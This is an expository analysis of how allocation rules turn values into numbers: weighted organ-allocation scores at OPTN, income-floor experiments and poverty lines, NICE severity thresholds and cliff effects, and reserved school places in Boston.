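The older rules sorted patients into classes. A patient inside a circle around the donor's hospital, for example, came before a patient just outside it. Continuous distribution, the approach that OPTN has been developing since then, replaces these boundaries with a composite score, which is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ *wₖ* × *rₖ*

The patient's rating *rₖ* on each attribute runs from 0 to 1, and the weights *wₖ* add up to 100.

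Lungs were the first organ to get such a score, in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the formulas. Urgency has a weight of 25 and a rating of (25ˢ − 1)/24, where *s* is the share of the coming year that the patient is expected to lose without a transplant. Post-transplant survival also has a weight of 25, and its rating is the share of the first five years after the transplant that the patient is expected to live. The invented patients below are adults who differ only in urgency, blood type and distance from the donor.

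| | Patient X | Points | Patient Y | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 300 | 0.81 | 180 | 4.28 |
| Expected years alive in the five years after a transplant | 4 | 20.00 | 4 | 20.00 |
| Blood type | A | 0.30 | O | 5.00 |
| Nautical miles from the donor's hospital | 100 | 8.84 | 1,000 | 7.18 |
| Total | | 29.95 | | 36.46 |

Y is offered the lungs first. But Y gets only about a sixth of the available points for urgency, despite being expected to live only half the year without a transplant, because the curve gives most of the points to patients very close to death. A straight line would give Y nearly 13 points. The committee can use medical data to estimate how long Y is likely to live, but someone has to decide how fast the points should rise as that time shrinks.

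Urgency and survival are each worth up to 25 points, but a patient gets the full urgency score for losing one year of life while waiting and the full survival score for living five years after the transplant. A day of life lost while waiting therefore counts, on average, five times as much as a day gained afterwards.

### The weights hidden in the old lung rule

Before asking anyone for new weights, OPTN hired the research firm RTI International to estimate how much weight the old rule's classes had implicitly given each factor. RTI studied past match runs, the ranked lists of patients that the rule had produced for each donor, and looked for a points system that approximated those rankings. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that proximity had 81% of the weight in that system and urgency had 7%.

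The 81% comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, probably further than lungs could travel in practice. If points fell evenly with distance, a range of 1,000 miles would bring proximity down to about 49%. Alcorn confirms that proximity still outweighed every other factor over less extreme distances, though by a much smaller margin. The 4% for age is also misleading, because it favoured adults over children for lungs from adult donors.

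### The 2020 lung exercise

In 2020, a group of 196 people compared six attributes in pairs, rating each pair from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one extremely more important than the other). The analytic hierarchy process turned these ratings into weights. People who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average.

Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of participants and patients 31%. Most of the "patients" had already received a transplant or were related to a recipient, so people still waiting for lungs had little say. Alcorn reminded the committee that this was not a public opinion survey.

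The groups disagreed on some points:

- Hospital staff were the only group to put urgency first.
- Staff of the organisations that recover organs put previous living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last.
- When asked to weigh only urgency against survival after the transplant, the general public gave urgency 36%. Hospital staff gave it 56%, and the old scoring formula had given it 67%.

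People within each group also disagreed. When weighing urgency against survival, some patients and some hospital staff gave extreme answers in favor of urgency, while others in both groups did so in favor of survival. The averages were moderate.

### From the exercise to the adopted rule

OPTN planned to compare the community's weights with those of the old rule and the committee, and with the requirements of federal law, then simulate several options. The table shows the percentages at each stage. In the community column, six occupational and patient groups count equally, whatever their size.

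| Attribute | Old rule | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Adopted, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Age (under 18 in the new rule) | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Hard to match biologically | 5 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Previous living donor | – | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Proximity or placement efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

(Alcorn prints 10 for the committee's weight on biology, but the stated split of 54% for equity and 46% for utility requires 19.)

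The committee had made several choices before anyone took part. It added previous living donors, who had no priority under the old rule. It expanded the biological factors from blood type alone to include height and antibodies that make a patient reject many donors' organs. It combined these three factors into one attribute because clinical data could put them on a common scale. It also spent 2019 and much of 2020 building the rating scales.

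Other changes came later. The adopted rule gives urgency 7 more points and survival 6 more points than the community did, and gives living donors less than half the weight. The adopted weights differ from the community's by a total of 24 points and from the committee's own answers by 32, so they are somewhat closer to the community's.

The definition of "survival" also changed, from living at least one year after a transplant in the question participants considered to five years in the adopted rule. One participant had written that a year was too short, and another would have voted differently on longer-term outcomes. The change suits both of them, but the 19% was based on one-year survival.

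Whether the final rule leans towards equity depends on how one labels its parts. OPTN counts urgency as utility, which leaves equity with 40% of the points, down from about half in both sets of answers. Someone who sees helping the sickest as giving priority to the worst off could count urgency's 25 points as equity, raising its share to 65%.

### Kidneys and pancreases in 2022

Two more exercises followed in early 2022, with patients making up a smaller share of participants. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, Larkin (2022) reports 431 participants, of whom 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1%, or about four people, were from the general public or "other". Participants gave medical urgency the highest priority and placement efficiency the lowest.

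Larkin presents two versions of the weights, one counting every participant equally and the other counting every group equally. The first mostly reflects the views of professionals. In the second, those four or so people have as much influence as about 280 hospital staff, so the weights depend heavily on who happened to take part from the smallest group. Neither version comes close to reflecting a representative sample.

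This time participants compared descriptions of patients, such as "a very nearby candidate". Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN added that the other candidate was very far away and the kidney would need a very long flight. The correction was sensible, but early participants had already answered without it.

Some commenters asked for things that one fixed weight can't express. Several wanted distance to count for more when a kidney had lower expected quality, because such kidneys are more likely to go unused while distant hospitals consider them.

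*Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (White, 2022) reports 390 participants, 63% of them from transplant hospitals and 12% patients. Patients who are biologically hard to match ranked first, and placement efficiency again ranked last. One participant objected to the question about previous living donors because people who need a pancreas have diabetes and are unlikely to have donated a kidney.

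### Searching 50,000 kidney policies

No one can tell from a single weight how many children will get a kidney, because that also depends on the rating scales, the other weights, and who is waiting when a donor dies. The kidney committee therefore worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), using simulations that replay the arrival of donors and patients under a proposed rule. The first round tested extreme cases, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*. The wider search covered about 50,000 simulated policies and produced four policies to put forward.

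The method reverses the order of the earlier exercises. Committee members first say which results they want, and the search then finds weights that produce them. In October 2023, the members were focusing on access for patients with many antibodies, transplant rates for children, and travel distances (OPTN, 2023).

Suppose a search has left three policies, with these invented results.

| Policy | Children transplanted per 100 waiting | Hard-to-match patients transplanted per 100 waiting | Median distance |
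|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | 200 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 300 |

A committee that wants the best result for hard-to-match patients picks policy 3. If it requires that at least 45 children in 100 get a kidney, it has to pick policy 2. If it caps the median distance at 150, only policy 1 is left.

This makes the value choice clearer for the committee. People can argue about "five fewer children in exchange for ten more hard-to-match patients", but "raise biology from 15 to 18" means little to anyone who hasn't seen the simulations. However, much of the specifier's discretion moves to choosing which results to list. A group without its own column in the table can lose a lot without anyone noticing, and a limit such as 45 in 100 now shapes the allocation as a weight did before. The 2022 participants had compared types of patient, but nobody had asked them how many transplants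 for one group they would give up for another.

The committee left some choices out of the search. It considered matching longer-lasting kidneys to patients expected to live longer across the whole range, but kept the existing 20% rule, partly because it doubted its measures of kidney quality and patient survival.

### What happened after the lung change

OPTN changed the blood type part of the lung rule from 27 September 2023, within seven months of the rule's introduction, because type O patients had unequal access under the new score. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other blood types can accept those lungs too. The points for X and Y above are the corrected ones.

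The overall results were encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reviews early studies that found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. It also reports longer travel, and that patients with type O blood or many antibodies were still at a disadvantage. Hartwig chairs OPTN's lung committee, so he is well informed but not a neutral judge.

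The next change came from a different concern: organ recovery organisations sometimes skip the ranking and offer an organ to someone further down, often to place it quickly. In October 2025, HRSA reported that this practice had become more common for lungs at about the time the new score was introduced. The lung committee had planned to help type O patients further, but OPTN's board told it to work on simpler logistics first.

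The committee modelled heavier weights on placement efficiency. OPTN (2025) reports that its chair would not endorse any policy that raised deaths on the waiting list, and the models linked weights above 15% to more deaths. The limit on deaths therefore pointed to a maximum weight, much as in the kidney search.

By then the skipping of patients was already falling. At a meeting that OPTN (2025) summarises, one member suspected that closer scrutiny had changed behaviour and asked colleagues to wait. The score had stayed the same while skipping fell, so it can't have been the only cause of the skipping. Board members could reply that skipping might rise again once the scrutiny eased.

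According to the minutes in OPTN (2025), the whole committee was uncomfortable with changing the rule, but it voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that a compromise of a 15% weight and a new distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board had to act. On 20 November 2025, the board adopted both as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2.

OPTN describes the change mainly as raising one weight from 10% to 15% and cutting the others in proportion. For X and Y, the new distance scale matters more than the change in weights.

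| Rule | X | Y | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, old distance scale | 29.95 | 36.46 | Y by 6.51 |
| New weights, old distance scale | 33.20 | 38.43 | Y by 5.23 |
| Old weights, new distance scale | 29.91 | 31.78 | Y by 1.87 |
| New weights, new distance scale | 33.14 | 31.41 | X by 1.73 |

The new scale drops steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. A patient at 1,000 miles used to get 1.25 points fewer than one at 400 miles, and now gets 9 fewer. It took both changes to put X ahead of Y, but the larger one doesn't show up in the percentages.

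The board had raised the priority of the attribute that participants ranked last in all three exercises. A defender could fairly say that participants were judging which patients deserve priority and were never asked what to do if their ranking wasn't followed, but that was also a reason to ask them. The new rule took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the emergency vote, which left enough time to hold the public comment period first. That period lasted about six weeks, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026).

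Much of the response was hostile. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), backed by 17 other patient groups, had asked why the board had overridden its experts and warned that more hard-to-match patients would die. RT Magazine reports that researchers in Ohio modelled the change and found that emphasising distance pushes these patients further down the list. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington asked OPTN to suspend the rule in comments on its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

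One commenter there, Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution, first stressed the harm to equity and then changed his mind. He argued that giving more weight to nearness leaves hospitals with less reason to list and keep patients in an extreme state of illness. This, he said, may save more years of life in the long run, even if deaths on the waiting list rise at first. No data yet show whether he is right.

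The number of comments is a poor guide to opinion. The Lung Transplant Foundation counted nearly 350 comments sent through its website, which offered a one-minute template for opponents. The emergency rule expires after twelve months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts or replaces it.

### The kidney proposal in late 2026

Kidneys still have no composite score of this kind. HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025 until OPTN had dealt with the skipping of patients. It said it wanted new allocation rules to rest on reliable data. One kidney committee member was disappointed and thought OPTN could do both jobs at the same time. The chair described the project as "shelved for now" and recalled that its aim had shifted from converting the existing rule into a score to improving that rule.

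The committee has since turned to smaller tasks, such as improving patient education. OPTN (2025) still listed the kidney score as paused in November 2025, and there was no public sign of a restart by October 2026. The answers from the 431 people who compared kidney patients in 2022 have not yet affected any offers through the new score.

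## How is a minimum given a number?

Two groups can agree that everyone should have enough and still disagree by thousands of dollars about how much that is. In the best-known experiments where people had to settle both points, reported in *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992), groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland chose a principle for distributing income, and any group that wanted a minimum had to say how high it should be.

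### Choosing behind a veil

A handbook introduced four principles:

- maximise the lowest income, which was the researchers' version of Rawls's principle;
- maximise the average income, as the economist John Harsanyi had argued;
- maximise the average subject to a stated floor (the floor-constrained average);
- maximise the average while keeping the gap between the highest and lowest incomes within a stated range.

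Students had to pass a short test on these principles, and they could propose others. They then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot.

Students did not know what they would earn when their group made its decision. In most sessions, each student then drew an income class at random. In the others, pay depended on correcting spelling mistakes in difficult sociological prose, a task students learned about only after the decision. Nearly all groups had to agree unanimously. If they could not, the researchers paid them according to a distribution picked at random.

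Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 (78%) chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average with no conditions, seven limited the range of incomes, and one maximised the lowest income. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) had already reported the same preference from the early sessions.

The decision matched every member's own preference in only 20 of 76 groups that voted unanimously. The other groups had accepted a compromise.

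### One principle, opposite results

The handbook used the following yearly incomes to explain the principles. The percentages show how much of the population is in each class.

| Income class | Share | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
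| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

With a floor of up to $12,000, the floor-constrained average selects distribution 1. It selects distribution 3 if the floor is above $12,000 but no higher than $14,000, and distribution 4 if the floor is above $14,000 but no higher than $15,000. Distribution 2 is never selected, because distribution 3 has both a higher minimum and a higher average.

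A floor of $12,000 therefore gives the same result as Harsanyi's principle, and a floor of $15,000 the same result as Rawls's, so a group that agrees to set a floor has decided very little until it also agrees on the amount.

The floors that groups chose varied a good deal, both within and between sites.

| Site | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 | $2,608 |
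| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 | $2,962 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 | $3,901 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 | $4,413 |

Two more Maryland groups tied their floor to the average income instead of naming an amount.

The groups did not set these floors for the handbook's example, but applying them to it shows how much they differ. More than 60% of the floors would lead to distribution 1. About one in six is above $15,000, and no distribution in the example meets a floor that high. In such cases the researchers used the distribution with the highest floor, here distribution 4. A typical North American group and a typical Polish group would thus have endorsed the same principle but selected distributions at opposite ends of the table.

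### What moved the floor

Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa ran the Polish sessions at Warsaw University as a replication. Of the 12 Polish groups that agreed on a principle, nine chose a floor, two a limited range and one the highest average. Another seven failed to agree, but the organisers had told them to vote after five minutes and ended the discussion at the first deadlock. North American groups could talk for as long as they wanted, and all agreed.

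Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to explain why some groups set higher floors than others. They asked students how far they agreed with four statements, such as that relative equality of wealth is a good thing, and averaged the answers within each group. Average support for redistribution explained 44% of the variation in the floors. Adding the site of the experiment raised this to 57%. Age, background and the other attitudes they measured explained little.

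In the discussions, one student worried that people would no longer bother to get a degree if the floor were $18,000. Another thought $10,000 would pay for food and shelter but leave people wanting to earn more. The researchers conclude that the students chose the principle through impartial reasoning but set the amount by bargaining, since they held different values.

If they are right, a floor taken from a single group mostly reflects who happened to be in that group. Maryland's standard deviation of $3,901 means that one group could easily have chosen a floor $4,000 from the site's average. Averaging nine groups would cut the typical error to about $1,300 (3,901/√9). It would not remove the difference between Maryland and Warsaw, so the specifier would still have to decide whose views the average should represent.

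Students who worked under a floor kept supporting the principle. In the sessions with a spelling task, the researchers taxed the higher earners to bring everyone up to the floor in each of three rounds of work. Among 105 students, 68 ranked the floor-constrained average first before the work and 66 afterwards. But they ranked it without a specified amount, so the rankings don't show whether they still thought the floor was at the right level.

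### Did the experiment favour a compromise?

The choice of principles on offer may have helped the floor win. The floor was a middle option between two extremes, and people could support a higher or lower one depending on how much sympathy they had for the poor. The principles of Rawls and Harsanyi could not be adjusted in this way.

The handbook's wording may also have helped the floor. It said that the floor "guaranteed" everyone a minimum, but that under Rawls's principle no one's income could go up unless this also raised the incomes at the very bottom. That sounds harsher than the rule the researchers applied, which picked the distribution with the highest minimum.

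Early critics worried that the talk of justice encouraged students to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore ran some sessions with a handbook that never mentioned justice and spoke of "rules" instead of "principles". The average floor hardly changed, at $12,413 compared with $12,125 in the ordinary version. However, each average comes from only four groups, so the test could have missed a small or moderate effect.

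Other results count against the idea that students were following the researchers' lead. In some sessions the researchers skipped the discussion and announced a floor of $9,900. Half of the 50 students ranked the floor-constrained average first before the announcement, and half did so after it. In the groups that held a discussion, the share ranking it first rose from 58% to 70%. Students seem to have been persuaded more by each other's arguments than by the researchers' decision.

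None of this fully answers the objection about the menu. Students could propose other principles, but they all started from the same four, and 57% ranked the floor first after reading only the short descriptions. The experiments are good evidence that people want to protect the poorest without giving up a high average, but weaker evidence that they prefer a strict floor to, say, a weighted mix of the minimum and the average, which was not on the list.

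In a German experiment, Wolf and Lenger (2013, *Choosing Inequality*) instead changed the setting so that income depended largely on what participants had "inherited" and only partly on their work. Participants accepted stark inequality as long as there was a high floor, and complete equality never lasted. This suggests that support for a floor does not depend on believing that people have earned their incomes.

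### Who votes, and by what rule

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues repeated the design with 94 American groups that included students and other local residents. *The Deliberative Justice Project* reproduces their handbook, which gave each principle a slogan. The slogan for the floor was "Ensure everyone has enough to get by", and the alternatives included "I keep what I earn" and "Help those who have the least". Few people would object to the floor's slogan. Its wording also suggests a modest amount, and "enough to live decently" might have produced a higher one.

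This time groups could choose only from a fixed list of principles. In a sample transcript, one participant asked whether the group could combine a floor with a limit on the range, and the moderator said they had to pick one.

*Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* reports an average floor of $27,074, with a standard deviation of $8,287 and a range from $0 to $50,000. These amounts are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because prices had risen and the instructions had changed. The new handbook told participants to imagine a household with one earner and two other people, while the earlier one referred only to family incomes.

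The researchers varied the number of women in each group and rolled a die to decide whether the group needed a majority or a unanimous vote. The table shows how much higher the floor was in mixed groups with a majority of women or of liberals, with standard errors in brackets.

| Voting rule | Majority of women | Majority of liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | +$3,578 (2,050) | +$42 (3,035) |
| Unanimity | +$87 (2,498) | +$8,296 (3,483) |

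These estimates are too uncertain to show that women raise the floor under majority rule and liberals raise it under unanimity. The effect for women is statistically significant at the usual level only if one assumes in advance that it can't be negative. The difference between $3,578 and $87 is also about the same size as its standard error, roughly $3,200.

The voting rule made no clear difference by itself. For groups at the same site with neither majority, the estimated floor was about $20,200 under majority rule and $22,000 under unanimity, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence that group members' political views matter is stronger, since it agrees with what Frohlich and Oppenheimer found.

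### What a higher floor does to the household fund

The students in these experiments chose a floor without knowing exactly what it would cost, but we can calculate that for the household fund. The table shows what the floor-first split pays at different per-person floors.

| Floor per person | Paid for shortfalls | Left for contributions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 2,000 | 800 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
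| 400 | 200 | 1,800 | 720 | 180 | 640 | 460 |
| 500 | 900 | 1,100 | 440 | 510 | 630 | 420 |
| 600 | 1,600 | 400 | 160 | 840 | 620 | 380 |
| 650 | 1,950 | 50 | 20 | 1,005 | 615 | 360 |

Raising the floor shifts the program from rewarding contributions to equalising incomes. At 300, nobody is below the floor and the fund pays purely by contribution. At about 657, A gets nothing and the other three households end up with the same income per person. Above that, the shortfalls exceed 2,000 and the fund cannot meet the floor.

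Between 400 and 657, raising the floor by 10 gives B another 33, of which 28 comes from A, 4 from D and 1 from C.

D's loss is surprising because D has the lowest income per person. D's shortfall grows by 10, but the four households' combined shortfall grows by 70, mostly because B has four members. That leaves 70 less for contributions, and D would have received a fifth of that, or 14, so it loses 4 overall. A participant who raised the floor to help the poorest household would make it worse off.

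### Asking people what they need

The specifier can use a survey instead of group bargaining, asking people how much income they would need to get by. Richer people usually name higher amounts, so the specifier must decide whose answers to use.

Dutch economists developed one solution in the 1970s. They looked for the income at which people say they need exactly what they have. If *M* is the amount a person names and *Y* is that person's income, the relationship is often close to

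ln *M* = *a* + *b* ln *Y*

where *b* is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the answers rise with income. Setting *M* equal to *Y* gives a floor of e^(*a*/(1 − *b*)).

Suppose single people with an income of 400 say they need 500, those with 900 say 750, and those with 1,600 say 1,000. These invented answers fit *b* = 0.5 and *a* = ln 25, so the floor is 625. People below that income typically say they need more than they have, and people above it say they could manage on less.

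The same survey could support other floors. If the three groups are equally large, the average answer is 750, more than the household fund can cover. A specifier who trusts the poorest group to know what life on a low income is like would use that group's answer, 500. Household A would get 440 with a floor of 500, but only 90 with a floor of 625.

Answers from either end of the income scale may be unreliable. People who have been poor for a long time may have learned to expect little, while the well-off may count comforts as necessities. The Dutch method gives most influence to people near the line, who have recent experience of managing on about that much. But it assumes they all mean the same thing by "getting by", and one person may be thinking of food and rent while another includes a holiday.

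Researchers can also use surveys to ask people at what point having enough becomes having too much. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns and colleagues studied this "riches line" in the Netherlands by showing people descriptions of families with increasingly luxurious lives. Concrete descriptions are easier to judge than sums of money, but the specifier then has to work out what each standard of living costs.

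A riches line could limit who shares in the remainder, but it can't replace a floor. With a floor of 600 and a riches line of 1,000 per person, A would get 100 instead of 160, because its income is already 900. The other 60 would go to B, C and D in proportion to what they paid in. Participants would have to approve this use separately, because they may think someone has more than enough without thinking that person should lose a reward.

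### Borrowing an official line

The specifier can use an official poverty line instead of running a survey, but officials drew up these lines for particular purposes. The American line dates from the 1960s, when Mollie Orshansky of the Social Security Administration multiplied the cost of a cheap diet by three, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median.

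Both lines are public and hard for a specifier to manipulate, but neither directly measures what people need today. Food now takes a much smaller share of most American budgets, and there is no special reason for need to begin at 60% of the median rather than 50% or 70%. Participants who say "enough to live on" might accept such a line, but the specifier should show them the amount and ask whether it is enough.

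### Thresholds for severe illness

England's rules for new medicines use several thresholds at once. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to pay for, introduced a severity weighting in 2022. To apply it, NICE compares the quality-adjusted life years that patients can expect under existing treatment with those that people of the same age and sex would normally have. The absolute shortfall is the number of these years that patients lose, and the proportional shortfall is the fraction they lose.

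| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight on each year gained |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 years | Less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to less than 18 years | 85% to less than 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 years or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. The absolute measure favours younger patients, who have more years to lose. The proportional measure lets older patients qualify as well, because an illness can take nearly all of a short remaining life.

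Studies of public preferences generally support some extra weight for severe illness but differ on how much. NICE also had to consider its budget, so it designed the new weights to have about the same overall impact as the end-of-life bonus they replaced. It would therefore be wrong to present 1.2 and 1.7 as numbers the public chose.

### Cliff effects

A cliff effect is a large change in the result caused by a tiny change near a threshold. Suppose patients would normally expect 20 quality-adjusted life years. If an illness takes away 17.9 of those years, each year gained from a new medicine gets a weight of 1.2. If it takes away 18, the weight is 1.7, and the highest price at which the medicine counts as good value rises by 42%. That 0.1-year difference is about five weeks in full health, far less than the usual uncertainty in such forecasts.

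NICE could avoid sudden jumps in the weight by letting it rise steadily from 1 at a shortfall of 12 years to 1.7 at 18 years. An extra 0.1 years would then add only about 0.01 to the weight. But small errors in estimating the shortfall would affect every medicine in that range, whereas with fixed steps they matter only near a threshold. A sliding scale is still fairer to patients near a threshold, and companies would gain less from arguing over a few weeks of shortfall.

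A small change in the floor can also change which of the four income distributions is chosen. Raising the floor from $12,000 to $12,001 replaces distribution 1 with distribution 3, and half the population loses $3,000 a year. About a third of the groups had chosen exactly $10,000 or $12,000, which suggests they were picking round numbers and did not intend a $1 difference to matter so much.

A specifier could soften this by subtracting a penalty for shortfalls instead of ruling distributions out. Suppose the penalty is three times the average shortfall across the population. With a floor of $13,000, distribution 1 leaves a tenth of people $1,000 short, an average of $100. Its score drops by $300, to $20,450, so it still beats distribution 3. With a floor of $14,000, its score drops to $19,400 and distribution 3 wins. The result still switches at some point, since there are only four options,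 but a shortfall of one dollar no longer disqualifies an option. However, the specifier has to justify multiplying the average shortfall by three rather than some other number.

Cliffs are most harmful when people know about them in advance. Imagine a program that pays 300 to any single person with an income below 600. Someone who earns 599 ends up with 899, while someone who earns 601 gets no payment, so earning 2 more leaves a person 298 worse off. The program could instead reduce the payment by 50 for every 100 earned above 600, so that it runs out at 1,200. But it would then pay many people who are above the line, which costs more or means lower payments for everyone.

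The floor-first split has no cliff of this kind, because it pays only each household's shortfall. But it weakens the incentive to earn, which worried many of the students in the experiments. With a floor of 600, if D earns another 100, its payment falls from 380 to 300, so it keeps only 20 of the 100.

Covering 80% of each shortfall would let D keep 36, but B would have only 578 per person, so the fund would no longer guarantee the minimum. A rule can't fully guarantee a minimum and also let people below it keep most of what they earn, unless the fund is large enough to keep paying people above the minimum.

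### Absolute and relative floors

A floor can be absolute, meaning a fixed amount of money or a fixed list of goods, or relative, meaning it depends on what other people have. The students in the first experiments could use either kind, and the two Maryland groups that tied their floor to the average chose a relative one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected a fair floor to be lower in China than in the United States.

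The case for an absolute floor is that hunger and cold do not depend on other people's incomes. But the ability to take part in society does depend on them, which is the case for a relative floor. For example, once everyone else has a phone and internet access, a household may need them to apply for jobs.

A relative floor also needs a reference group, and using the claimants themselves can defeat the floor's purpose. The median income per person among the eight members of the four households is 400, so a floor at 60% of the median is 240. Nobody falls below it, so the fund would treat no household as needy and pay A 800. If the fund instead uses a national median of 1,000, the floor is 600 and A gets 160.

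When the floor is tied to the national median, a recession can change payments to households whose own incomes have stayed the same. If the median falls to 800, the floor falls to 480, A's payment rises from 160 to 496, and B's falls from 840 to 444. To prevent this, the specifier could let the floor rise with the median but never fall below its earlier purchasing power.

### Keeping the number up to date

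If a floor stays at 600 while prices rise, it gradually stops being enough. Officials have mostly raised the American poverty line in step with prices, which has kept its purchasing power roughly constant, but it has fallen well behind typical incomes. Raising a floor with typical incomes instead makes it a relative floor, even if the participants intended an absolute one.

The program's other amounts, such as the fund, also have to rise with prices. Suppose prices rise by 5% and the specifier raises the floor to 630, but the fund stays at 2,000 and household incomes don't change. A's payment drops from 160 to 76. After another 5% rise in prices, the floor would be 661.50, and the fund could no longer bring every household up to it. If the fund and all incomes also rose by 5% a year, every payment would rise by 5% and keep its purchasing power.

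Automatic updates don't detect changes in what people consider "enough". To find those changes, the specifier has to repeat the original questions every few years, ideally with the same wording, because otherwise a new answer could reflect the new wording instead of a new view.

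## What happens when each principle gets its own share of the places?

A reserve sets aside part of the supply for one principle or group and allocates the rest by another principle. Unlike a points system, it doesn't need a common scale for the principles. A school can keep half its places for children who live nearby and fill the other half by lottery, without deciding how many streets of distance equal a good lottery number.

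Reserves appeal to people who disagree because each camp gets part of the supply, and the camps only have to bargain over how large each part is. But some claimants usually qualify for both parts, and the specifier must decide which part their place comes from. That depends on the order in which the procedure fills the parts (the processing order).

### Four places, two orders

Suppose a school has four places and reserves two for locals (L). The other two are open to both locals and outsiders (O). A lottery ranks the applicants in the order L1, O1, L2, O2, L3, L4.

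| Procedure | Who gets the reserved places | Who gets the open places | Locals admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | – | L1, O1, L2, O2 | 2 |
| Reserved places first | L1, L2 | O1, O2 | 2 |
| Open places first | L2, L3 | L1, O1 | 3 |

If the school fills the reserved places first, they go to L1 and L2, who would have got in anyway, so the reserve doesn't change who gets in. If it fills the open places first, L1 takes one of those and the reserved places go to L2 and L3, so L3 gets in instead of O2.

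Filling reserved places first guarantees a minimum number of locals, so reserving two places matters only if fewer than two locals would otherwise get in. Reserved places filled last add locals to those who win open places. Here, three locals would get in with one reserved place filled last, compared with two if two reserved places were filled first.

The same arithmetic works for larger numbers. Suppose 100 locals and 100 outsiders compete for 100 places, *r* of which the school reserves for locals. If it fills the open places first, the two groups split them about evenly, and locals get on average

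(100 − *r*)/2 + *r* = 50 + *r*/2

Filling the reserved places first gives locals about 50 places or *r*, the number reserved, whichever is larger. Reserving half the places therefore admits about 50 locals if the reserved places are filled first and about 75 if they are filled last.

### Boston's walk zones

Boston divided its school places this way for more than a decade. When the city stopped using race and ethnicity to place pupils in 1999, many people wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted families to keep a wider choice. The school committee gave local children priority for half of each school's places, instead of all of them. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, by Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), quotes the official policy: "half of the seats at a given school are subject to walk zone preference". A walk zone covered the area within a mile of the school,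 according to *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014).

Several procedures fit Boston's policy of giving local children priority for half of a school's places. *Lexicographic Choice Under Variable Capacity Constraints* (2019) counts any order of filling places as serving the policy's purpose if the numbers of walk-zone and open places differ by at most one. Boston filled the walk-zone places first, without realising how much the order mattered. Local children got only about half the places at popular schools, although they could also compete for the open half.

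In *Reserve Design* (2018), Dur, Kominers and colleagues explained the puzzle by rerunning admissions for 2009 to 2012 under different rules, with the same lottery numbers and lists of preferred schools. Reusing the lists is reasonable because Boston's method gave families no reason to misstate their preferences. The table shows the percentage of applicants who got a place at a school in their walk zone. K1 and K2 are the kindergarten grades.

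| Rule | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2 | 47.2 | 39.1 |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| Same 50-50 split, open places first | 54.8 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Walk-zone priority for every place | 57.4 | 56.5 | 44.5 |

Abolishing the priority would have changed the result for only 3% of Boston's K1 applicants, while applying it to every place would have changed the result for 19%.

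Locals who missed a walk-zone place competed for the open places with poor lottery numbers, because the locals with the best numbers already had places. Outsiders also now outnumbered them. A second lottery for the open places would fix only the problem of poor lottery numbers. In the example with 100 places, the remaining 50 locals would win about 17 of the 50 open places, for a total of 67 instead of 75. In the Boston data, a second lottery raised the K1 figure by less than two percentage points and left slightly more children without any place.

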